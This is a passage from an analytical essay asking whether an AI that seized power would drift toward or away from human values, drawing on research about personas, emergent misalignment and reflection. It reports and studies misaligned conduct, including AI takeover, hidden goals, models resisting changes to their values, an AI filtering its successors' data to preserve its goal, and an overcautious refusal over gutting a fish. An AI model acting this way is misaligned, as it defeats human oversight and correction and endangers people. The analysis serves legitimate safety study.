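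The base version of Qwen could already solve about 61 per cent of the problems, and reward training made its reasoning no harder to follow than training by example did. Llama and Gemma could each solve fewer than one in ten at first, and reward training made their reasoning harder to follow. Copies of the same model also had more trouble reading one another's reasoning after reward training than after training by example, which suggests each copy had drifted in its own direction.

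A model that writes strangely might still have the same goals, so this is only indirect evidence about values. But we would expect it if human habits last only where they are useful in training. The AIs in charge after a takeover would presumably work on many problems that no human had solved, and Sullivan and Koller found drift under those conditions. If the AIs' goals drifted as these models' language did, they would move away from their human starting point in many directions.

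The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects reward to become more important than imitation. He thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learned by imitating human data. But he expects that AI that doesn't learn by imitating people at all will probably come before superintelligence. Even if developers keep using pretraining, he thinks reinforcement learning will increasingly influence how AIs behave. His forecast is about technology that doesn't exist yet, but if it is right, we can learn little from language models about the AIs most likely to take over.

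### Whether later AIs would keep learning from people

After a takeover, the pull would last only as long as each new AI started from human text or from a model trained on it, just as every generation in the experiment by Guo and colleagues started from the same base model. A stored copy of the text would be enough, even if no people were alive. If each AI instead trained its successor from scratch on text of its own, the prior would change along with the AIs. With a prior of 0.9 for the alien goal, the drift in the worked example reverses. Human-like AIs have alien successors 75 per cent of the time, and the long-run human-like share is 10 per cent.

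A ruling AI might keep using human text for a while because it is a convenient source of knowledge. It could also replace the text with its own writing, which might be more accurate and better suited to its work. Liu and colleagues show how this could pass on values that nobody deliberately put in the text. They had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from standard tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models took on some of their teachers' political preferences, even though the training data contained no explicit questions about opinions. This happened with all three tests, and also when teacher and student came from different model families. An AI interested in growing crystals might therefore pass on some of that interest to models trained on its plumbing textbook.

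An AI that wanted to preserve its goal would also resist the pull, by discarding successors that cared less about crystals or by filtering out the text that made them care less. Training on human text would then change its successors' goals only in ways that the AI failed to notice or didn't think worth correcting.

The outcome might depend on whether an alien AI has a human-like successor before the AIs permanently stop learning from human text. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each generation that they stop. If actions match goals 80 per cent of the time, as in the first version of the example, the chance that a human-like successor comes first is about 99 per cent. If actions match goals 99.99 per cent of the time, that chance falls to about 9 per cent. The pull of human text is therefore most likely to matter early, while AIs are still bad at passing on their goals and depend on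 what people wrote.

Another reason to doubt that the pull would be strong is that, if the AI that took over was trained on human text, that training had already failed once to give it human-compatible goals. Suppose we first thought it equally likely that such training produces human-like goals 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time. After seeing one AI turn out alien, we should give the 90 per cent rate a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10 per cent. If the AI's successors then learned from the same text in the same way, the expected long-run share of human-like AIs would fall from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. The failure would be weaker evidence if it came from an unusual mistake in post-training that later AIs had no reason to repeat.

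## What values the pull of human text leads to

Human text expresses many conflicting values. It includes sermons by saints, orders from tyrants, and a century of stories about machines that exterminate their makers. An AI that drifted all the way back to what it learned from people could therefore have thoroughly human-like values that are still incompatible with human goals. Even if the pull of human text is strong, we need to know which of these values it leads to.

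### A cast of characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, suggests that pretraining produces a language model that can imitate a huge range of characters, or personas. To predict how a speech by Barack Obama continues, for example, the model needs some representation of what Obama believes and how he talks. It needs the same for a murderer in a novel or an angry stranger on a web forum. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to.

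On this account, every training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. When developers reward an answer, the model becomes more like the characters who would have given it, including in ways the developers never considered. The drift equation used earlier had a single centre, μ. If Marks and colleagues are right, human text supplies many centres, and an AI's later training and current situation determine which one it drifts toward.

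Some of the evidence is encouraging. Lu and colleagues, as described by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant lies at one end, close to helpful human professionals, and the direction exists before post-training.

But the Assistant is also an AI, and much of what people have written about AIs is alarming. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a goal of making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in its post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. More likely, the model filled in the kind of secret goal that AIs usually have in stories.

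They are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything a model does. On one view, the model is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. On another, it is more like an operating system on which characters run, and has no goals. One of their tests doesn't fit either view neatly. In a message to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model favours and one it strongly dislikes, and the model has to write the user's next word, which gives the result. The model gave the result that led to the favoured task a probability of 88 per cent, and the other result 1 per cent. The pretrained version usually gave the two about equal chances. Post-training had therefore created a preference that affected more than the Assistant's own lines. If a powerful AI had goals that belonged to no character, knowing which characters appear in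 human text would do little to help us predict where those goals would drift.

### How a narrow change can bring out a villain

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then expressed wishes to harm humans or take over the world, although neither appeared in the new training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The persona account explains it easily, because a programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious in general.

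A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. Training on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising real bullying would teach the child to bully. The effect also occurs with characters who aren't villains. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, as if its character lived in the nineteenth century.

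Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity that was stronger in the misaligned versions. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening this pattern. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so the training seems to have brought out a villainous character that the model had already learned from human text.

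An AI that has overthrown humanity has a much worse record than one that has written bad code. Suppose 90 per cent of the characters a model might play are decent and 10 per cent are malicious, and that a decent character would seize power 1 per cent of the time and a malicious one half the time. Multiplying each group's share by its rate of seizing power gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for decent characters and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for malicious ones. After a seizure of power, the probability that the character is malicious has therefore risen from 10 to about 85 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the probability rises whenever malicious characters are more likely than decent ones to seize power. A model that learned from this history would have reason to predict that an AI in its position behaves badly.

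Its successors might learn the same lesson. Marks and colleagues note that later AIs already train on text containing information about earlier ones, which may gradually build up a shared idea of what an AI is. After a takeover, that text would include a real AI that had done what the fictional ones did. The ruling AI could also write the history itself. A version in which the takeover saved the world from nuclear war would suggest a different character, just as writing insecure code does when a user has asked for it.

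A human-like villain could also be worse for people than the crystal-grower, since a vengeful character might keep them alive to torment them. Marks and colleagues worry that present models may portray the Assistant as resentful if it is a human-like character that believes people have mistreated it.

Villains are also among the first things a model learns to represent. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its training. They had each copy continue stories about a character who meant harm and about one who didn't, then subtracted the average internal activity for the harmless character from the average for the harmful one. The result is a persona vector, a direction that represents "evil", and adding it to a model's activity makes its answers more evil.

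Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The evil vector reached full effect after about 12 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is because evil is simple and common online. Vectors from very early copies of the model still worked on the finished assistant. Post-training on preferences between answers weakened the evil vector's effect but did not remove it.

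This shows that a model keeps the ability to represent an evil character, as a novelist can, but not that it tends to become one. Still, if later training wore off, or a ruling AI trained its successors on something only a malicious character would do, that character could still emerge.

### Values that large models share

Some values may recur across models whatever character they play. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that would explain each model's choices.

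In their statistical model, an outcome x has an average utility u(x) and a variance v(x), because a model may not give the same answer every time. The probability that it prefers x to y is

P = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / √(v(x) + v(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If x is better by one unit and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The more capable a model was, the better such scores predicted its choices. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models.

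More capable models also had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping human training text is the cause. If they are right, this similarity is the best evidence that human text pulls models toward common values as well as common facts. But this is only a hypothesis, and similar post-training at different companies could also make models agree.

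Some of the models' values were unwelcome. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country. By this measure, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. If asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

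On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the number of lives adds the same utility. If the curve held for the whole population, the gain from keeping eight million people instead of one would be about 70 per cent of the gain from keeping eight billion (ln 8,000,000 is 15.9 and ln 8,000,000,000 is 22.8). A ruling AI with this utility function would have some reason to preserve humanity, but might accept losing 99.9 per cent of us in exchange for something else it valued. The curve was fitted to short survey answers, so it doesn't show what an AI would actually do with humanity. But an AI could value human life in a recognisably human way, with little sensitivity to large numbers, and still allow enormous losses.

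A more welcome result was that larger models were generally more averse to outcomes that gave them coercive power (power based on physical force), though a few capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed in future. This unwillingness is worrying while people still want to correct AIs, and after a takeover it would give a ruling AI another reason to resist drift in any direction.

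All of these utilities come from forced choices between two options, which a model answers with a single letter. When Mazeika and colleagues let the models answer freely, even the largest chose their highest-utility option only a little over 60 per cent of the time. We can learn something about how a model acts from its utilities, but not enough to predict what it would do if it had military power.

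### What people write about AI

If the Assistant imitates the AIs described in its training text, changing that text should change its behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained almost identically except for the material about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and a second on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AIs in dangerous situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

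The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model has to design its successor. It can build one that is faithful to the developers' specification, or one that appears to follow it but is loyal to the model's own values. Some scenarios resembled those in the invented documents, and others came from textbook material that the researchers had held back.

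| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, familiar scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Stories about good AIs therefore had a much larger effect than stories about bad ones. Adding stories about bad AIs made no difference to the model's behavior in the held-out scenarios, perhaps because ordinary text already has plenty of them. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so ordinary text seems to have left the model close to indifferent rather than strongly misaligned.

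Post-training narrowed the gap but did not close it. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs also behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

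Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put the desired character into the training text. Another model, following a written set of principles, wrote short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the training documents. For example, a comment in the future assistant's voice might follow a harmful document and explain what was wrong with it. The reflections made up only 0.55 per cent of the training text. Some models were trained on them throughout pretraining, and others were trained on the same reflections only near the end.

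In moral dilemmas that training had not covered, models trained on the reflections from the start put truthfulness and justice first, while the other models put learning and creativity first. Early reflections also led to fewer risky choices than late ones, and the advantage grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller training run to 19 in a larger one. Late reflections were enough to make models resist attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers, but did not change the models' priorities. The benefits shrank when post-training did not match the character from pretraining.

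The two studies disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement by adding stories about good AIs only in the last 10 per cent of training before post-training. The disagreement might be due to the texts, since Tice and colleagues used stories about how AIs act and Minder and colleagues used reflections on what to value, or to the tests, which also differed. But both studies suggest that a very small part of the training text can have a large effect on the character a model adopts.

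This is only partly good news for people after a takeover, because a ruling AI could move the attractor as easily as developers can, with 1 per cent of the text. The crystal-growing AI could escape the influence of human writing without discarding any of it. It could train its successors on every novel and physics textbook and add a few million stories about admirable AIs that grow crystals.

### Where conversations between AIs settle

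AIs in charge of the world would presumably spend far more time talking to one another than to us. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they often drifted into what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that this happened in more than 90 per cent of these conversations. The copies began with philosophy, moved on to thanking each other, and ended in brief symbolic messages.

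One suggested explanation is that each copy responds to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth. If every message made a tendency 5 per cent stronger, it would be about 19 times as strong after 60 messages. The same mechanism could amplify unpleasant tendencies, so two slightly suspicious AIs might make each other paranoid.

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates on 20 controversial topics, most of them 20 turns long. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, which can be treated as a point in space. When a model debated a copy of itself, the debates began in a region shared by all the models and gradually moved to regions that differed from model to model. When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's usual region, but by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku tended to pass on its habits, such as commenting on the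 debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

To measure how distinct these regions are, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between one model's final messages and its nearest neighbour's by the spread of the model's own messages. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. However, the average squared distance equals the sum of the two models' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore can't be less than 1, and two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The better evidence for distinct regions is that repeated debates ended in similar places, and that the regions still appeared when neither copy had a side to defend. Even so, two models could write in very different styles and have the same values.

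Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, measured something closer to values. They gave eight models a questionnaire that psychologists use to ask people whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (having intentions, not just mechanisms). The models' average was below the human average on all four scales.

Post-training may be responsible. The researchers compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The pretrained version scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, and just below it for enticing. The post-trained version scored significantly lower on good, safe and alive. The researchers suggest that a model which learns to look for harm in every request may come to represent the world as more dangerous. They compared only one such pair of models, so the result could be peculiar to Llama.

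If this model drifted back toward its pretraining, it might express a more positive view of the world. But it would also become less safe, because post-training had made it respond safely more often to requests about hazardous chemicals, drugs and pathogens.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also let copies of seven models talk to each other for 60 messages, with no task. Four of the models, each from a different company, settled into the bliss state within the first half of the conversation, and the other three mostly did not. After these conversations, the models with room for improvement responded safely to harmful requests more often, and the increase was largest after conversations that ended in bliss.

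These results don't establish that AIs left to themselves become serene and harmless, because the blissful conversations came mostly from different models than the others, and the difference may be due to the models. With one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less successful. A response counted as safe if it didn't help someone with a dangerous request, which is very different from an AI looking after humans it has defeated. The models also became more inclined to think that truth and morality are relative, which people should not necessarily welcome in a ruler.

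The AIs in these conversations also had no outside events to respond to. AIs that ran mines and power stations would keep receiving news of floods and broken machines, which might prevent them from settling into any such state. Their parameters would also stay the same unless somebody trained a successor on the transcripts.

### Whether human-like is close enough

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) gives the most hopeful reading of the influence of human text. It compares AI training with evolution, which couldn't make our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and harmlessness before anyone trains it to be an assistant, so its motives are more likely to use those concepts, though it could understand them perfectly and not care about being honest or harmless.

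He adds that people who count strange behaviour as evidence that AIs are alien should count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that they aren't. When he wrote, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI misbehaving to pursue a truly alien long-term goal. The bad behaviour mostly served recognisable ends, such as finishing a task or surviving. He still thinks it quite plausible that these systems' underlying motives are alien.

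He also argues that alien motives can be safe. An AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from honesty that matches it throughout training, may still tell the truth in every situation it actually meets. Two honest people might disagree about odd hypothetical cases without either being a liar. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably even if its method is inhuman and clever tricks can fool it.

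Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, they accept that emergent misalignment is mildly good news, because if bad behaviours come together, good ones may too, and a model may contain something like a direction for goodness. But they doubt that this direction would lead to real goodness if a superintelligence optimised hard for it. It might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They cite an older model that refused, on ethical grounds, to explain how to gut a fish.

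Both sides could be right, because a small error in an AI's idea of goodness can be harmless when the AI makes modest use of that idea but ruinous when it reshapes everything to fit. Suppose a model's direction for goodness is about 11 degrees away from the true one. Moving a distance k along it takes the world 0.98k in the right direction and 0.2k sideways. If the harm from sideways movement is half the square of its distance, the net gain is about 0.98k − 0.02k². This is close to 8 when k is 10 and reaches its maximum when k is about 25. The gain is gone by the time k is 50, and when k is 100 there is a net loss of about 100.

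Carlsmith grants something like this for an AI that pursues a long-term goal as hard as it can. His case for safety concerns AIs that use their concepts as filters to reject certain actions, in particular chances to seize power. He compares this to recognising a cat, as opposed to creating the most cat-like image possible. An AI that has already taken over did not reject its chance to seize power, but the distinction is still useful after a takeover. To stay in the survivable region, the crystal-grower's successors might need only a rule against killing or tormenting people, and they could follow it with a slightly odd concept of a person. To reach the near-human region, they would have to create something of great value, and errors in their concepts would matter much more.

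Even the simple rule could fail. Carlsmith discusses the worry that an AI with a strong goal will search for whatever its rules don't forbid. A rule against killing or tormenting people would not stop an AI from keeping them unconscious in containers, as in the earlier example.

Yudkowsky and Soares's second objection is that an AI can contain a concept of goodness without being driven by it. A language model can speak well of ethics in one conversation and act badly in the next. They think the important question is what drives the machinery that picks the model's persona. Neither the concept of goodness nor the evil vector shows what an AI would do if nobody could stop it.

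Human text gives little guidance on how someone with absolute power over humanity would behave, because nobody has ever had it outside fiction and religion. Real tyrants feared assassins, and they needed soldiers and taxpayers, which gave even the cruel ones a reason to keep most of their subjects alive. To predict how a character without such needs would behave, a model has to extrapolate from kings, gods and fictional machines. The closest real example may be our power over other animals. People have pampered some species, farmed others in terrible conditions, and wiped out many without much noticing. An AI that treated us entirely as a human might could do any of these.

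The change in power could also reveal what a character was like all along. A reader of the post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (Bostock, 2026) suggested that training might favour an obedient character who secretly resents its work. Such a character would behave well until it believed it no longer had to care what humans think. Human text includes many servants who turn on their masters once they can.

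Bostock argues that pretraining text contains no output from a superintelligence, so selecting among the characters in that text cannot produce one. Even the vast, kindly machine minds in Iain M. Banks's novels say only what a clever human thought such minds might say. Developers would have to build the extra ability by rewarding a model for solving problems, which is very different from how people learn and mature. Bostock accepts that today's Claude seems to be a decent character, but expects it to grow into something a decent human would not have become.

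One reply is that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no kind superintelligence to copy either, so the problem isn't peculiar to AI. Another is that a model's existing motives might carry over as its abilities grow, since it doesn't suddenly notice that it has become superintelligent and start guessing how such a being would behave. That seems plausible while the model's work resembles what people do. But Marks and colleagues expect that models might become less like human characters if developers trained them in very unfamiliar settings, such as directly running equipment in hundreds of scattered factories, which a ruling AI would do every day.

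## Whether reflection would bring an alien mind closer to human values

Most of the drift discussed so far happens to an AI, but an AI could also change its goals on purpose, by thinking about whether they are the right ones. People sometimes do this. For example, a woman who has always eaten meat might read about slaughterhouses, see that her diet conflicts with her dislike of cruelty, and become a vegetarian. If knowledge and long thought tend to make people kinder, perhaps they would make the crystal-grower kinder too.

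An agent that reflects notices a conflict among its goals, applies some standard to resolve it, and changes itself accordingly. The woman could also have resolved her conflict by deciding that cruelty to animals doesn't matter. She could tell from the conflict only that something had to change, and her standards determined what.

The philosopher John Rawls called the end point of this process reflective equilibrium. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes it as the state people reach when they keep revising their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two no longer conflict. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, suggests that a person may reach different end points depending on the order in which they consider the arguments, or may never settle.

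Philosophers have used computer models to test whether reflection leads agents to agree. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that simulated reflection increased agreement but did not lead to a unique result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every agent is certain to reach its own equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard to get a whole community to settle on a small number of equilibria. An AI could therefore reflect until its goals were fully consistent and still want something alien to humans, such as making crystals.

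### What humans might converge on

The best-known account of where reflection might take humanity is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. The AI should then act on the wishes that people would share.

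In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters, Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If we extrapolate that hope, the later Fred is horrified that he wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky calls the result "humane", meaning what humans wish they were rather than what they are.

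Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone's wishes would converge. The AI would have to estimate how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, how far they contradict one another, and how hard they would be to explain to the person's present self. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, has the AI act only to the extent that most extrapolated humans would want the same things. Nearly all of them might object to becoming paperclips but agree on little else. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page lists that possibility among the plan's main problems and adds that he considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

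The procedure gives a kind answer for Fred because Fred already wishes he were kinder. If we applied it to the crystal-grower, we would expect a crystal-grower that knew more chemistry.

The philosopher Michael Smith thinks that all fully rational creatures would end up with the same desires about moral matters, a claim Hassan examines in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. Smith points out that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that people once disagreed about slavery and women's rights as stubbornly as they now disagree about other issues. If he is right, an AI that reasoned well enough would come to share our better desires, whatever desires it started with.

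Hassan replies that people can come to agree for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. Audiences are swayed by skilled speakers and even by good-looking ones. In an experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their reports of the movement differed widely at first but converged once they had to describe it to the rest of the group. Power can also produce agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of the Mormon church, whose president received a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after heavy pressure from the US government.

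Hassan criticizes the inference from agreement to moral facts, but his examples also weaken the case for expecting an AI to converge on human views. If human views converged because people suffered for dissenting, an AI that ruled alone would face no such pressure from us. AIs that ruled as a group might press one another toward agreement, but there is no obvious reason they would agree on something humans like.

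### A basin of attraction

A more modest hope is that reflection would correct an AI whose values began close enough to ours. Christiano argued that corrigibility, the disposition to help one's overseers correct one's mistakes, has a basin of attraction. This is the set of starting points from which an AI would move toward corrigibility. As Barnett's critic argued about drift, an AI that aims to do what people want has a reason to correct its errors about what that is. By the same reasoning, Christiano argued that such an AI would want to build successors that share its overseers' preferences, even if it does not yet share them perfectly itself.

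The researcher Roger Dearnaley extends this argument, in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, to any sufficiently capable AI that starts near enough to full alignment. He gives three requirements:

- The AI must be willing to change its goals, and to keep changing them while they are still wrong. It can't use its present goals to decide whether to replace them, because they will always favour themselves.
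- It must steer those changes by what humans want, which means that it must care about what they want.
- Its changes must bring it closer to human values overall, without taking it out of the basin on the way.

Suppose the basin includes any AI whose idea of human values contains less than 50 units of error. Such an AI recognises enough of its mistakes that each round of reflection removes a tenth of the error, while accidentally adding one unit. Above 50 units, an AI recognises no mistakes, and each round only adds one unit. An AI that starts at 40 goes to 37, then 34.3, and eventually settles near 10 rather than zero. An AI that starts at 60 goes to 61, then 62, and its error keeps growing.

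Dearnaley thinks a capable AI could reason its way to the first two requirements. He argues that because people made it, its purpose is whatever they intended or should have intended, just as the purpose of a beaver's dam is to keep the water deep. But an AI could accept this argument and not care. Yudkowsky and Soares use humans to make this point in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another page of the supplement to their book. We know that evolution shaped us to spread our genes, yet most people would rather love a few children than spend their lives donating sperm or eggs. Dearnaley would answer that evolved creatures and manufactured ones have different kinds of purpose. That may be so, but it affects only what the AI should conclude about its purpose, and he accepts that an AI with no interest in what we want "clearly isn't inside the basin".

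The crystal-grower fails his second requirement. Most AIs that had seized power would fail it too, since nearly everyone would have objected to the seizure, and an AI guided by what people want would have heeded those objections. The most likely exception is an AI that took over because it sincerely misjudged what people would want on reflection. For that AI, a broad basin could make the disaster temporary rather than permanent.

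Even then, Wei Dai points out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that the overseers' own preferences may be distorted. Overseers may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, and they may also have bad preferences about how to form preferences, such as a taste for advisers who agree with them. An AI that faithfully learned what such people want could inherit both faults. Dai therefore concludes that Christiano's argument needs a second basin, around people's true values, which nobody has shown to exist.

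One commenter guessed that the basin is very thin in some directions and thick in others. An AI could recover from many wrong opinions if it had sound methods for finding mistakes, but with bad methods it might not recover from any. Another commenter worried that humans and a well-meaning AI would influence each other for generations, through steps that might each look reasonable to the people alive at the time, and might end up somewhere we would rightly consider terrible.

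### Standards that come from the same mind

An AI outside the basin would judge its goals by its own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with how it would treat its factual beliefs. If it keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments, it has a reason to fix the fault whatever its goals are, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. It has no such reason to change a strange final goal, because it would judge the goal by that same goal, like the paperclip-maker deciding whether to preserve ecosystems. It also might never get bored of the goal, since it may have no equivalent of human boredom.

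Yudkowsky and Soares accept that many people become kinder as they grow wiser, and that such people tend to choose harmony when they feel torn between harmony and spite. But they see this as a fact about some humans. A serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably just become more dangerous. An AI that doesn't care about people probably doesn't wish that it did. Its conflict might be between whatever leads it to encourage users' delusions and whatever leads it to make things up, and no way of settling that conflict has much to do with kindness.

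If an AI learned some kindness in training, reflection might remove it. Human kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and raise more children, but other traits could have served the same purpose. A creature could earn trust by keeping its promises for purely selfish reasons, or by letting others read its mind. Kindness also varies in how far one adopts another person's aims, how long one is patient, and which kinds of cheating one punishes. Evolution shaped these details for creatures with our brains and way of life. We may feel other people's pain partly because we imagine their minds with the same machinery that runs our own, and an AI built differently might never acquire that habit.

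An AI trained to be nice could end up with something that resembles kindness only in familiar situations. It might be considerate when it thinks about a particular person and ruthless when it thinks about strategy in the abstract. If it noticed the difference, it could decide that it should be considerate everywhere, but it could equally decide that the strategic view is correct and that being considerate is a bad habit.

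An alien mind would become more consistent whether reflection moved it toward human values or away from them. Small influences might decide which happens. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know several people who trace their adult philosophy to one thought on a particular day in early childhood. Some of them doubt they would have had the same thought later if something had interrupted them.

The argument that reflection would not bring an alien mind closer to human values is strongest for a mind built without human data. A language model has learned how people argue about right and wrong as well as what they conclude, so its standards for revising its goals might be more human than the goals are. If later training had given such a model a passion for crystals, reflection might help it see the passion as odd. But the model would have to apply human standards to itself, and it could instead use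 them only to predict what a human would say.

### People who walk a hundred miles

Even minds that start with very similar values may drift apart as they reflect. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be near each other, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. If their directions differ by 10 degrees, they will be 1.7 metres apart after ten metres and about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles.

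On this view, people agree as much as they do partly because they have done little moral reflection. They also agree about goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both support curing malaria. Like the classical and negative utilitarians, they might disagree badly once technology let each of them pursue their ideal much further.

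Greater intelligence would remove some disagreements, because many come from factual mistakes or from errors people would admit if someone pointed them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that it would remove the rest, at least if there is no moral truth. They call the remaining choices free parameters. Two people who both became classical utilitarians after reflection would still have to decide what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which possible experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes many nobody has ever had.

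The method of reflection can vary too. Whoever is reflecting has to decide how much weight to give an intuition against a simple theory, which arguments count as persuasive, how far they are willing to move from their present views, and whether to care about consistency at all. One person may want to accept whatever conclusion the arguments support, while another would reject any conclusion that required them to stop favouring their own children.

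Suppose ten such questions are open. If two minds have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they agree on all ten about 35 per cent of the time. If the chance is 50 per cent, they agree on all ten about once in a thousand times. These numbers are invented, but they show why a shared starting point matters so much, and why an alien mind would be far less likely than another human to agree with a human on all ten.

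The argument also affects the near-human region, which depends on what we would value on reflection. If reflection can lead humans to many different values, that region has no single location. In the random-walk model, if humans and an AI both reflect, each taking independent random steps of length s, the expected squared distance between them grows by 2s² each round, twice as fast as when only the AI moves. Carlsmith raises a related difficulty in *On the limits of idealized values*. He had been inclined to think that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, but he worries that this may not pick out one answer, and that choosing how to idealise yourself already requires values.

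### An AI that loves novelty

Suppose an AI has taken over. It strongly wants to create things that have never existed, and it weakly wants people to be all right. These desires conflict because people like much of their lives to stay the same. They eat the same breakfast every day and sing their children songs that their grandparents sang. The AI notices the conflict and thinks about how to resolve it.

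Reflection could go well. The AI might notice that it cares about people only while it is watching them, find this arbitrary, and extend its concern to everybody. It might then ask what it means for people to be all right, learn that they mostly want to run their own lives, and set aside the Earth for them. It would give up almost nothing by doing so, because it could pursue originality in billions of other galaxies. Its concern for people doesn't need to be the stronger drive for this to happen. Similarly, a man who greatly enjoys sneering at his opponents, and feels only slightly uneasy about it, may one day decide that the unease is justified and stop.

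The same AI could reflect just as carefully and reach a terrible result. It might notice that it is concerned about people only when it is watching them, and delete that concern as a glitch. Or it might reconcile the concern with its drive for novelty by using people as the source of novelty. It would give each generation new senses, new bodies and new kinds of grief, and decide that "all right" means "never the same twice". With no conflict left between its drives, the AI would have no further reason to change.

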